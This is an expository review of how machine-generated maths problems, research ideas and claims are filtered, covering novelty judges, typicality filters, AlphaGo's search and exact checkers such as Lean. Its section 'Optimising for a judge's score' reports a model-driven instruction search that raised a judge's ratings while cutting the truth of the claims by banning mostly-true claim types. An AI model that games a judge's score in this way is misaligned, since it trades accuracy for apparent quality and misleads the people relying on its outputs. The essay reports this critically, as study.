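*SPARQ* (Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens without an exact check. A language model generated about 300,000 variations of 7,500 human-written maths problems, along with intended answers. A smaller student model, Gemma-2-9B, then tried each problem 16 times. *SPARQ* defined a problem's *quality* as 1 minus the student's success rate, but set it to zero if the rate was below 10% or above 90%. A problem that the student solved 4 times out of 16 has a quality of 0.75.

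Quality here means difficulty. The only evidence that an intended answer is correct is that the student sometimes reaches it. A wrong answer can pass if the student makes the same mistake, and a valid problem that the student never solves gets a quality of zero. The researchers measured diversity by the skills each problem required, such as algebra combined with the pigeonhole principle.

They discarded the problems with zero quality and selected equal-sized training sets from the rest, by quality, by diversity, by both or at random. They tested the trained students on MATH, which resembles the original problems, and on the harder AIME competition.

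- Selecting for both did best at nearly every size. With about 32,000 examples, the student scored 45.5% on MATH. The advantage over random selection reached 3 points at some sizes.
- Selecting for quality alone helped more on MATH than selecting for diversity alone.
- Selecting for diversity alone raised pass@96 on AIME from 19%, with random selection, to 25%. This was about as good as selecting for both, but the advantage became clear only with at least 16 attempts per problem.

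These results support keeping unusual material even when the filter can't guarantee that it is correct.

Using the same scores inside a loop was less successful. One version of the generator kept building on a quality-diversity archive of its hardest problems, while a simpler version always started again from the human-written ones. The archive produced more varied training data, with 3,000 combinations of skills instead of 2,000, but the student trained on it scored 44% on MATH, compared with 47% for the simpler version.

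Havrilla and colleagues suspect the quality score was partly to blame. When they compared the intended answers with those of a stronger model, the answers differed more often on harder problems, so those problems were more likely to be invalid. An invalid problem could therefore enter the archive because it looked difficult, and its variations were likely to be invalid too. Errors couldn't multiply this way in the one-time selection, where difficult problems improved the student despite their errors. The archive also yielded fewer usable training examples from the same number of problems, so the experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

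### Rejecting duplicates and obvious ideas

Too much variety can make a dataset harder to learn from. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) had GPT-5-mini write 1,000 exam questions in 200 separate batches. With an ordinary prompt, 34% of the questions in the last 50 batches were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50.

They added two filters. The first has the model estimate how likely another language model is to produce the same idea, and discards the idea if the estimate is 10% or more. The second discards any idea whose embedding has a similarity above 0.85 to that of an accepted idea. The full method also rewrites the prompt for each batch to steer the model towards neglected categories. It eliminated the near-duplicates and still accepted 919 of the 1,000 questions.

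The problem appeared when the researchers trained a classifier to recognise each question's category. They dropped categories with fewer than 10 questions and set aside a fifth of the rest for testing, which left only 197 training examples. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 1.2%, compared with 33.2% for the ordinary prompt. The next table covers at most five categories.

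| Method | Similarity cutoff | Training examples | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, no filters | None | 355 | 83.8% |
| Both filters | 0.85 | 147 | 43.5% |
| Both filters and changing prompts | 0.85 | 54 | 12.7% |
| Both filters and changing prompts | 0.90 | 164 | 44.9% |

Lingo and Chhajer blame the small training set and recommend the looser cutoff for repetitive subjects. But the cutoff can't fully explain why the training set was so small. With the same cutoff of 0.85 and no changing prompts, the filters accepted fewer questions (845) but left more training examples across all categories (508 instead of 197). The changing prompts apparently spread the questions over many small categories, most of which the researchers then dropped.

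The ordinary prompt's 83.8% is also hard to interpret. Each classifier was tested on questions from its own dataset, so near-duplicates of training questions could appear in the test set and make the task easier. The 12.7% comes from only 14 test questions. On packaging ideas, where the ordinary prompt produced much less repetition, the full method raised the classifier's score from 15.2% to 30.5%.

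The filter against obvious ideas does roughly the opposite of a typicality filter. It would have rejected 852 of 1,000 packaging ideas from an ordinary prompt, and 826 of those weren't near-duplicates of earlier ideas. That may suit a brainstorming tool, but in a maths dataset it could remove most of the standard methods a student needs. The model's estimates of obviousness were also only weakly related to how central an idea was among the 1,000. The correlation between estimated probability and distance from the centre was −0.065. Neither filter checks whether a packaging idea would work or whether an exam question has a correct answer.

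### Which theorems people find interesting

Even a perfect correctness check leaves too much to keep, because a computer can generate true theorems endlessly and most are trivial. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) compared several measures of interest with mathematicians' choices. The main data came from Mathlib, a large library of theorems with machine-checked proofs, so all the candidates were correct.

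Gangloff used three signs that people had singled out a theorem: contributors had marked it as a main result of its file, it appeared on a curated list, or it had a name in the documentation. The table shows how often each measure ranked a theorem that people had singled out above one they hadn't. Random ranking would score 50%.

| Measure | Marked as main result | On a curated list | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
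| Length of proof relative to statement | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Depth of the chain of earlier results | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| Later use in other proofs | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| Combined features of statement and proof | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Language-model judge, shown the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Combined features and judge | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

No single measure did as well as the combination, and the judge added information that the features lacked. When Gangloff also showed the judge the proofs, the judge matched the features on main results and named theorems and beat them on curated lists. Gangloff attributes its lead on those lists to its knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and survey. That knowledge helps predict additions to such lists, but it may help less in recognising a result that could change the canon.

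People tended to single out theorems that were new compared with earlier results in the library, had long proofs relative to their statements and drew on several subfields. But they were less likely to choose theorems whose statements had high perplexity under a general language model. In this setting, a system that used perplexity to measure novelty would therefore often favour the wrong theorems.

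These measures should come after a correctness check, because a wrong proof can also be long, deep and drawn from several subfields. They are also weaker on informal mathematics, where nobody has recorded every step. In about 20,000 research papers, features of the statement alone ranked results highlighted in the introduction above others only 52.9% of the time, compared with 66.9% for a judge.

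Close variants are harder still. Gangloff had a language model write duller versions, such as special cases and weaker statements, of theorems that people had singled out. Without clues from the surrounding text, the features identified the original 33% of the time, compared with 21% for random choice. This small advantage didn't carry over to new types of variant.

New definitions pose a different problem, because their value lies mostly in what people later do with them. Features available when a definition is written ranked Mathlib's main definitions above others 60.9% of the time, while later use did so 67.7% of the time. Gangloff suggests that an exploring system could keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use.

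## Choosing ideas in automated research agents

Gangloff's theorems all came with machine-checked proofs, but an automated research agent has to choose among ideas before anyone knows which are right, because testing them all would cost too much. Usually, a language model reads some papers and proposes many ideas. The system then drops near-duplicates, searches the literature for earlier versions of the rest, has a judge rank what remains, and runs experiments on the top few.

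Only the experiments test whether an idea is correct. A literature search can show that an idea isn't new, but an idea may also be missing from the literature because everyone who thought of it saw that it was wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems and found that only 38% reported any method of checking novelty, although 83% had released their code.

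Some systems rank ideas by tournament. Google's Co-Scientist compares hypotheses in pairs through simulated reviews and turns the wins and losses into chess-style ratings. Ding and colleagues point out that a tournament amplifies whatever its judge rewards. If the judge slightly prefers familiar ideas, repeated comparisons strengthen that bias, just as taking more votes makes a model's most common answer more likely to win.

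### Judges compared with working scientists

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate machine-written hypotheses. For each preprint, language models received the scientific puzzle and its background, but not the scientists' own hypotheses, and proposed alternatives. The scientists then rated a selection of these from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to pursue each one. After the researchers removed careless responses, 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists remained.

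Three language-model judges rated the hypotheses with the same instructions. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any dimension, and a correlation of 0.35 would account for only about 12% of the variation in a linear fit. The judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Explicitly encouraging the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points. When most ideas get nearly the same score, small fluctuations determine which ones reach the top of the ranking.

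Simpler measures of novelty did no better. Bao and colleagues took pairs of hypotheses rated by the same scientist and tried to predict which one the scientist had found more novel. Perplexity, distance in meaning and the share of unusual word sequences all performed near chance. So scientists don't necessarily consider statistically surprising text novel, and a perplexity filter on research proposals may not reliably remove either derivative or original ideas. Language models that compared the two hypotheses directly were right 53–61% of the time, but their choices changed when the researchers rephrased the question in a logically equivalent way.

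Models also favour middle scores when the reference novelty scores come from human reviews of machine-learning ideas. In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) asked six models to score such ideas from 1 to 5. The models mostly answered 3 or 4, and five of the six never correctly identified an idea with a human score of 1 or 5. Their written explanations were much better, covering roughly 60–80% of the points that human experts had raised. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict the human score from a model's internal state at the end of its reasoning. It beat the best competing method by 22% on average, but its best version had an F1 score of only 25%.

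### Learning from expert ratings

Bao and colleagues got considerably better results from a reward model, which they made by fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. On unseen pairs in biology, it correctly picked the hypothesis the scientist had rated more novel 69% of the time, and the one rated more probable 67% of the time. The best general-purpose reward model they tried was right about novelty 49% of the time. For comparison, independent reviewers at 46 conferences agreed 61% of the time about which of two papers was better, although judging papers is a different task.

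Such a model inherits the scientists' preferences, which lean towards familiar ideas. In a regression predicting willingness to pursue a hypothesis, rated probability had a weight of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as less novel but more feasible and more probable, and were more willing to pursue them. This preference makes sense for scientists with limited budgets and careers to protect, but a judge trained on willingness alone would learn a typicality bias, much like one trained on helpfulness ratings.

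The scientists also knew that a machine had written the hypotheses, and the more senior ones were less willing to pursue them, even at the same rated quality. These figures reflect stated intentions rather than decisions to spend money, so what scientists would actually pursue may differ.

### Do judges overrate machine-written ideas?

Model judges in the same study gave machine-written hypotheses higher novelty scores than the authors' own. DeepSeek R1's scores averaged 7.30 for the machine-written hypotheses and 6.20 for the authors', and Gemini 2.5 Flash's averaged 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists rated only the machine-written hypotheses, so their ratings can't show whether the gap is a mistake.

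Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested this more directly. They reconstructed the research questions behind published computer-science papers, gave language models the earlier work those papers had built on, and had each model write five questions of its own. In 50 cases, two experts compared the paper's question with the best of GPT-5.5's five and chose the less obvious one, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often each side won.

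| Evaluator | Paper's question | GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The judges' figures are less bad than they look, because each judge scored all six questions together and GPT-5.5 won if any of its five scored higher than the paper's. Random ranking without ties would make GPT-5.5 win 83% of the time. The experts' preference is harder to discount, although the human questions were unusually strong because they came from papers in the most cited tenth of their subfields. The experts described many of the machine's questions as narrow and too closely tied to the background papers.

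Judges don't always favour machine-generated ideas. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) mixed abstracts of conference papers that reviewers had praised for originality with ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When judges assessed one idea at a time, the best of six separated the two groups with an F1 score of 89%. But in pairwise comparisons, telling a judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could reverse its choice on more than half of the pairs. This change improved one judge and made another worse. Supplying related papers or allowing more reasoning helped little.

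An expert also reviewed 30 pairs, 25 that the strongest pairwise judge had got wrong and five it had got right, and chose the human idea every time. So judges sometimes mistake a machine-written idea for the more original one, but how often depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. When a developer reports that a new system produces more novel ideas, the result may be due to how the prompt was worded.

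### Approving flawed plans and rejecting sound ones

An original idea can come with an experiment that couldn't test it. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,099 research plans from machine-learning conference submissions and removed the results. They labelled each plan sound or unsound based on the reviewers' soundness scores, leaving out plans with middling scores. Twelve language models then judged the plans under a standard prompt, which asked for a structured assessment, and a strict prompt, which told them to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong.

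| Average over 12 models | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound plans approved | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Sound plans approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |

The strict prompt mostly traded false acceptances for false rejections, much as a different perplexity threshold would. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plans are sound. Under the standard prompt, 92 of them pass along with 666 unsound plans, so 12% of the approved plans are sound. Under the strict prompt, 36 sound plans and 179 unsound ones pass, so 17% are sound. A laboratory that can run only 50 experiments can expect about 6 sound ones with the standard prompt, 8 with the strict prompt, and 5 if it picks at random.

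Under the strict prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 72% of the unsound plans and still approved 66% of the sound ones, while GPT-5.4 rejected every plan. The labels are imperfect because the reviewers had seen full papers, including the results. Experts judged another set of 327 plans from the plan alone, and the models still approved 64.8% of the unsound ones under the standard prompt.

### When the pool is narrow before filtering

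A filter can choose only from the ideas it receives, and agents tend to propose similar ones. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, collected 219,655 ideas from five agent frameworks, each running on five language models, across 155 research areas. Each run began with five related papers. The average distance in meaning between two ideas in the same area was 0.554, compared with 0.599 between human papers. The ideas were an average distance of 0.322 from the starting papers, while later human papers that cited at least one starting paper were 0.410 away. Only 10.5% of the ideas included a research question that was absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% introduced a new method.

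Judging inside the frameworks doesn't seem to be the main reason the ideas are alike. Ideas from a single prompt, without any ranking, were already more alike than human papers, with an average distance of 0.546. The average was 0.563 for Co-Scientist, which ranks ideas in a tournament, and 0.570 for ResearchAgent, which has other agents score each stage. The single-prompt version also couldn't search the literature, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judges.

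The size of the narrowing is less certain than its direction. An agent had to build on all five starting papers, while a later human paper could cite one of them in passing, which would put it further from the group. Sinhahajari and colleagues found that human research questions were closer in meaning to their background papers than the machine's were, even though experts had called the machine's questions narrow. Distance in meaning evidently differs from what experts call narrowness. Bao and colleagues also found no significant difference in diversity between human authors and models that reason at length before answering, though other models' hypotheses were more alike.

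The models in that study almost never proposed some kinds of idea, such as null hypotheses, which claim that an expected effect doesn't exist. About 0.8% of the human papers proposed one, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human paper proposed one, none of the models did, so a judge choosing among the models' ideas couldn't have picked one.

Agents may also propose good ideas that human researchers have overlooked. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents write over 90,000 proposals from literature published up to the end of 2025, then compared them with papers from 2026. The proposals shared ideas with the human papers only 18% as much as the human papers did with each other. In a blind review, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. So here too the most unusual proposals are weaker on average,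 though a few could still be excellent.

### From the page to the experiment

Experts can also overrate an idea before anyone has tried it. Chenglei Si and colleagues had language-processing researchers review machine-written and human ideas, and later had researchers carry out some of them. According to Zhong and colleagues, the machine ideas started with an advantage that narrowed after execution. Ding and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that high novelty ratings may not hold up when the ideas are tested. A reward model trained on ratings of untested ideas would learn this overestimate.

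Judges have a similar weakness. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, collected 26 pairs, each with an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. In ten pairs, a judge that read only the final text preferred the untested rewrite, and access to related literature didn't prevent this. A researcher may have made an idea plainer or more limited because an experiment failed, but the final text alone doesn't show that reason.

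### Claims whose truth is on record

All of these studies measure judges against people's opinions, which can be wrong. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, built a test in which they could look up the truth in two public tables of finished experiments. NAS-Bench-201 lists the accuracy of 15,625 small image-recognition networks on three datasets. Each network has a building block with six connections, called edges, and each edge carries one of five operations, including "none", which removes the edge. HPOBench lists results for 30,000 configurations of a simpler network on three tasks.

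Each claim names a change, a condition and a direction. One example is that setting edge 2 to a 3×3 convolution, a common image operation, has a lower effect on accuracy when edge 0 is "none" than when it isn't. To check this, a program takes the 12,500 networks in which edge 2 carries another operation, looks up how much accuracy changes when edge 2 becomes a 3×3 convolution, and computes

*d* = (average change where the condition holds) − (average change where it doesn't)

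A claim about NAS-Bench-201 counts as true if *d* has the stated direction and is at least 2 percentage points in size on all three datasets. In the example, *d* is −1.93, −2.73 and −2.57, so the claim is false because the first value is 0.07 points short of the threshold. Of the 1,740 possible claims about NAS-Bench-201, 198 are true (11%). For HPOBench, the threshold is 0.5 points, and 41 of the 296 possible claims are true (14%).

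To measure surprise, Yang and Shi had a panel of other language models estimate the probability of every claim without seeing any results. They then adjusted these estimates to fit the actual rate of true claims. A run that proposes several claims gets the score

*R* = Σ (*T* − π)

where *T* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the panel's adjusted probability. A true claim with π = 0.2 earns 0.8, while a true claim with π = 0.9 earns only 0.1. False claims lose 0.2 and 0.9 respectively. *R* is therefore the number of true claims beyond what the panel expected.

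A high *R* doesn't guarantee that most claims are true. Ten claims with π = 0.1 score 1 if two are true, while ten claims with π = 0.9 score 0 if nine are true. The researchers therefore also tracked *precision*, the share of claims that are true, and counted a higher *R* as an improvement only if precision stayed at or above 80% of its previous level.

### Drafting 30 claims and keeping 10

In the baseline, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten claims in a single response. In the best alternative, the model drafted 30 claims and a second call selected ten of them. That call's instructions were to keep claims that the model considered at least 55% likely but expected other models to rate below 50%. Another model had written this rule while searching for instructions that would raise an earlier version of the surprise score.

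In a preregistered test of 24 runs on NAS-Bench-201, Yang and Shi found that the two-step method raised *R* by 1.77 per run and precision from .79 to .83. Afterwards, they compared the rule with other ways of choosing ten claims.

| Method | *R* per run | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for ten claims directly | 1.10 | 79% |
| Draft 30, keep ten at random | 1.32 | 75% |
| Draft 30, keep the ten the model thinks likeliest | 0.91 | 82% |
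| Draft 30, apply the rule | 2.87 | 83% |
| Draft 30, keep the ten the panel doubts most | 3.42 | 66% |

The last method uses the same panel ratings that determine *R*, so an agent without access to the panel couldn't apply it.

Keeping the most likely claims is the closest of these methods to a typicality filter. It raised precision as much as the rule did, but *R* fell below the level of random selection, partly because the method discarded all 76 claims in the drafts about how two edges interact when neither is "none". Of those claims, 35 were true. Only 7% of such claims are true across the whole table, so some caution about them is justified. From a separate but similar set of drafts, the rule kept about 37 of 50 true claims of this type and 11 of 19 false ones. These results count false rejections directly, which isn't possible in studies that compare judges only with human opinion.

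### How far the result goes

Yang and Shi list many reasons for caution, including that the model didn't clearly follow the rule's wording. When they asked Sonnet separately how likely each claim was to be true, it gave a probability of at least 55% to only 27% of the claims it had kept, compared with 45% of those it had dropped. Only 5 of the 24 selection responses mentioned other models. The panel tended to doubt the kept claims, which were true more often than the rest, but nobody knows how the model picked them.

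Of the 1.77-point gain, 1.04 points came from more credit for true claims and 0.73 from smaller losses on false ones, mostly claims that narrowly missed the 2-point threshold. The convolution claim above made the largest single contribution. The panel gave it a probability of 97%, so every run that proposed it lost 0.97 points, and the baseline proposed it often. With a threshold of 1.5 points, this claim would count as true and almost all of the gain would come from true claims.

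The runs also often selected the same claims, with only 93 distinct claims among the 240 selected over 24 runs. Removing the ten claims that contributed most reduced the gain to 0.07, but this is a harsh test because it removes the claims that most favour the method. Resampling both runs and claims is fairer, and widens the 90% interval for the gain from 1.30–2.25 to 0.38–3.30, which still excludes zero. However, the gain was no longer distinguishable from zero when Sonnet's own separate probability estimates replaced the panel's.

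The researchers picked this method after the fact from 19 evaluations, then confirmed it in new runs with one model on one benchmark. On claims from GPT-6 Astra, the rule beat selecting the most likely claims by 1.08 on NAS-Bench-201 but did slightly worse on HPOBench. Both benchmarks' tables are public, so the models may remember some of the results. *R* measures how much a claim surprises language models, and a specialist might find the same claim obvious.

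### Optimising for a judge's score

The same kind of search produced a very different method when it looked for instructions that raised a judge's total rating. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, rated each set of claims for novelty and quality. The resulting instructions banned two types of claim "because experts find them obvious". These were the types most often true, and precision fell by 46–68%.

| Table | Model proposing the claims | Precision, direct | Precision, optimised for the judge |
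|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 79% | 43% |
| NAS-Bench-201 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 28% |
| NAS-Bench-201 | GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 26% |
| HPOBench | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 82% | 43% |
| HPOBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 42% |
| HPOBench | GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 35% |

The judge's ratings rose in every case where the researchers collected them. Even before the search, the judge tended to give higher novelty scores to claims the panel considered improbable. Most improbable claims are false, so raising that score works like novelty search without a correctness check. On HPOBench, the type of claim still allowed by the ban on obvious claims was true 80–96% of the time in the baseline but only 35–43% of the time under the optimised instructions, so the ban doesn't fully explain the loss. These results come from a single optimised set of instructions, so they show that the failure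 can happen but not how often.

*R* alone would not have revealed the problem in two of the six cases. On NAS-Bench-201, it rose by 0.88 for Sonnet and 1.04 for GPT-6 Astra even though precision fell sharply. The panel had also doubted many of the false claims, so they lowered *R* only slightly.

An earlier version of the surprise score was also faulty. It collected only the panel's probability that an effect was higher under the condition, then subtracted this from 100% to get the probability that it was lower. If a model gave a 20% chance of a higher effect, a 10% chance of a lower one and a 70% chance of no real difference, the score put the probability of a lower effect at 80% instead of 10%. More than half of the true claims were that an effect was lower, and none of them could count as surprising.

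Three rounds of pre-registered tests using the faulty score appeared to confirm that Claude models found more surprising truths after reading the results of about 100 cheap experiments. Most of the apparent gain disappeared when the researchers asked the panel about all three outcomes. Registering the analysis in advance had stopped them from adjusting it to suit the results, but it had also committed them to the faulty score.

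GPT-6 Astra used experimental results under the corrected score. Its *R* was about 1.4 points higher on both tables when it read the real results than when the researchers shuffled them among the same experiments. But its precision on NAS-Bench-201 was 69% when it proposed claims directly and only 50% when it read results. Precision did not drop this way on HPOBench, but asking for 40 claims in one response gave about the same *R* with two thirds of the tokens.

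## Checks that do not depend on familiarity

A system can use familiarity to decide what to examine first without using it to decide what to keep. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, worked this way. A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues describe how an earlier version with a similar design narrowed the search.

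DeepMind trained AlphaGo's policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the move a person had played. Its top choice matched the person's move 57% of the time. According to Google, there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol. A filter that kept only moves with a probability above 1% would have discarded it.

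### Weighing the prior against evidence

AlphaGo treated these probabilities as a starting point. It explored continuations by repeatedly stepping forward from the current position, each time following the move *a* with the largest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *u*(*s*, *a*), where *u*(*s*, *a*) ∝ *P*(*s*, *a*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

Here *s* is the position and *P* is the *prior*, the policy network's probability for the move. *N* is the number of times the search has tried the move from that position, and *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions those tries reached. The bonus *u* is larger for moves that people would play, but it shrinks as the search tries them more often.

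Each evaluation combined two estimates, and weighting them equally worked best. One came from a *value network* trained on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, to predict the winner. The other came from playing the game to its end with a fast but weak policy and applying the rules to determine who had won.

Suppose the prior is 50% for a familiar move and 0.01% for an unusual one. If their average evaluations (*Q*) were equal, the search would first try the unusual move after about 5,000 visits to the familiar one, because 0.5/5,000 = 0.0001/1. If the unusual move then gets better results, the search keeps returning to it, and when the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. A low prior can therefore delay a good move, or keep it from being played if time runs out first. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey reasons that move 37 must have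 had a very high *Q* to overcome its low prior.

The choice of prior also matters. Silver and colleagues trained a second policy network through self-play, and it won more than 80% of its games against the network that imitated people. But it guided the search less well, presumably because people choose a varied set of promising moves while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

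### What went wrong at move 78

Lee won the fourth game with the help of move 78, which Google also rated as a 1 in 10,000 choice. One explanation at the time was that AlphaGo also used its policy network's prior to anticipate its opponent's moves, so it might have spent too little effort on such an unlikely one.

Demis Hassabis, who led the team, wrote in posts on the day of the game that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply, move 79. The value network's output was around 70% at that point and dropped sharply only at move 87. *Human outsmarts AI*, on us-patent.info, reproduces the posts.

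The low prior could explain why AlphaGo hadn't prepared a reply, but it stopped mattering once Lee played the move, because the search then started from the new position. The value network's estimates also didn't reflect the damage for about eight moves. Low priors on Lee's follow-up moves may have contributed by steering the search away from the lines that exposed the mistake. These figures don't show how often the search had visited move 78 beforehand, so they can't separate the two causes. Aja Huang, one of the developers, later said the team had fixed the weakness and that AlphaGo would now keep its lead after move 78. The 70% may therefore have been accurate until AlphaGo replied.

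A value network is a judge in the sense used for language models. Its training labels came from the results of finished games rather than human opinion, which helps explain how it could favour a move that people wouldn't play. But it still had to extrapolate to unfamiliar positions.

### What exact checkers test

Under the rules of Go, the score of a finished board does not depend on how likely anyone was to play the moves. The same is true of other exact checkers, where a program compares the output with a specification that a person supplied in advance.

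| Checker | What a person supplies | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A formal statement, definitions and permitted axioms | Whether every step is valid and the steps establish the statement |
| Test suite | Inputs and the results they should produce | Whether the submitted program produces those results |
| Program evaluator | Constraints and a scoring formula | Whether the candidate meets the constraints, and its score |

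None of the checks in the table depends on how likely the model was to write the output. Lean accepts a valid proof whether the model writes it once in ten attempts or once in a million. Rarity matters only before the check, because a checker can't accept an output that the model never produces.

A July 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows how little a check may need. The conjecture concerns maps that take a point and compute each coordinate of a new point with a polynomial. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. The conjecture said that if this determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, the map is reversible. For example, the map from (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and subtracting *y*² reverses it.

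Levent Alpöge posted a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with a language model. According to Monash Lens' *‘Hello there the Jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, the map has determinant −2 everywhere but sends several points to the same place, so it has no inverse. The formula fits in one social media post, and checking it only requires calculating the determinant and substituting the points. The two-dimensional case remains open.

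### An exotic four-dimensional sphere

Most results need a much longer check. In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. Two spaces are topologically the same if a continuous one-to-one correspondence between them has a continuous inverse. They are smoothly the same if some such correspondence and its inverse also have derivatives of every order. The function *y* = *x*³ meets the first condition but not the second, because its inverse, the cube root, has no finite derivative at zero. According to the conjecture, every smooth space that is topologically the same as the ordinary four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly the same as it.

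Disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture takes only one exception, called an exotic sphere, but the proof has to rule out every smooth correspondence between it and the ordinary sphere. It can do this by showing that the two differ in an *invariant*, a quantity that must agree for any two spaces that are smoothly the same. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the formal proof uses a count of objects called nonabelian monopoles. Lean accepted the proof with only its standard axioms and no admitted steps, which are steps Lean is told to accept without proof.

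Besides this theorem, OpenAI's six papers claim that infinitely many exotic spheres exist, which the formal proof in Lean doesn't cover. A second argument for exotic spheres builds on "lasagna modules", which the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to define. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) joked that this argument might be nonsense because it had no Lean proof yet, and invited others to help write one. The existing Lean proof establishes that an exotic sphere exists, but each companion result needs its own check.

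Formal proofs used to take too long to write to serve as a routine filter. Grigori Perelman's 2002–2003 proof of the Poincaré conjecture took up fewer than 70 pages, and a book that filled in the details ran to more than 500. FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes how mathematicians and AI agents translated the proof into Lean and completed most of the work within half a month. At that speed, a developer can have an unfamiliar argument checked without relying on a referee's sense of what looks plausible.

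### The mathematics of late 2026

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from early December, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The Riemann hypothesis fell on November 20 to Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, using internal Claude models.

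Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. So models weren't succeeding mainly by testing unusual objects until one disproved a conjecture.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines a release in which OpenAI reported full or partial results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. Only about 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, three proofs had to be withdrawn and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

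The wave weakens the case for typicality filters, because as a model gets better at unfamiliar problems, dropping its atypical outputs improves accuracy less and discards more correct results. It doesn't isolate the effect of exact checking, because the models had also become much more capable.

### When an answer key becomes a typicality filter

A program can compare a number with an answer key exactly, without any measure of familiarity, but this only tests agreement with the key's writer. If the writer got a problem wrong, the check rejects every correct answer to it and accepts only the writer's mistake.

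Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *TheoPhysEval* with 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics. Experts supplied the problems and solutions, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers initially thought GPT-6 Astra had got several wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

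This problem gets worse as models improve. Suppose an answer key for 1,000 problems is wrong on 50 of them. Assume the model is equally accurate on all the problems and never repeats the key's mistakes.

| Model's true accuracy | Answers rejected | Correct answers among them | Share of rejections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 525 | 25 | 5% |
| 90% | 145 | 45 | 31% |
| 98% | 69 | 49 | 71% |

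A rejection is good evidence of an error when the model is weak, but with a strong model it is more a reason to check the answer key for mistakes.

The pattern was even more lopsided in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), where physicists reviewed 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol on six physics benchmarks. They blamed the question or its reference solution in 194 cases, the grading in 95, and the model in only 19 (6%). Some of the 194 cases involved ambiguous questions with no single right answer, so not all of them were false rejections.

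The 95 grading errors were false rejections. One problem was to find the tension in a rope around three balls of weight *P*. The model's answer was *P*/(3√6), which is equal to the answer key's √6*P*/18. The evaluator measured how many edits would turn one expression into the other, and gave the model's answer a score of zero. The evaluator is a typicality filter because it scores an answer by its distance from a stored expression instead of testing whether the two are equal.

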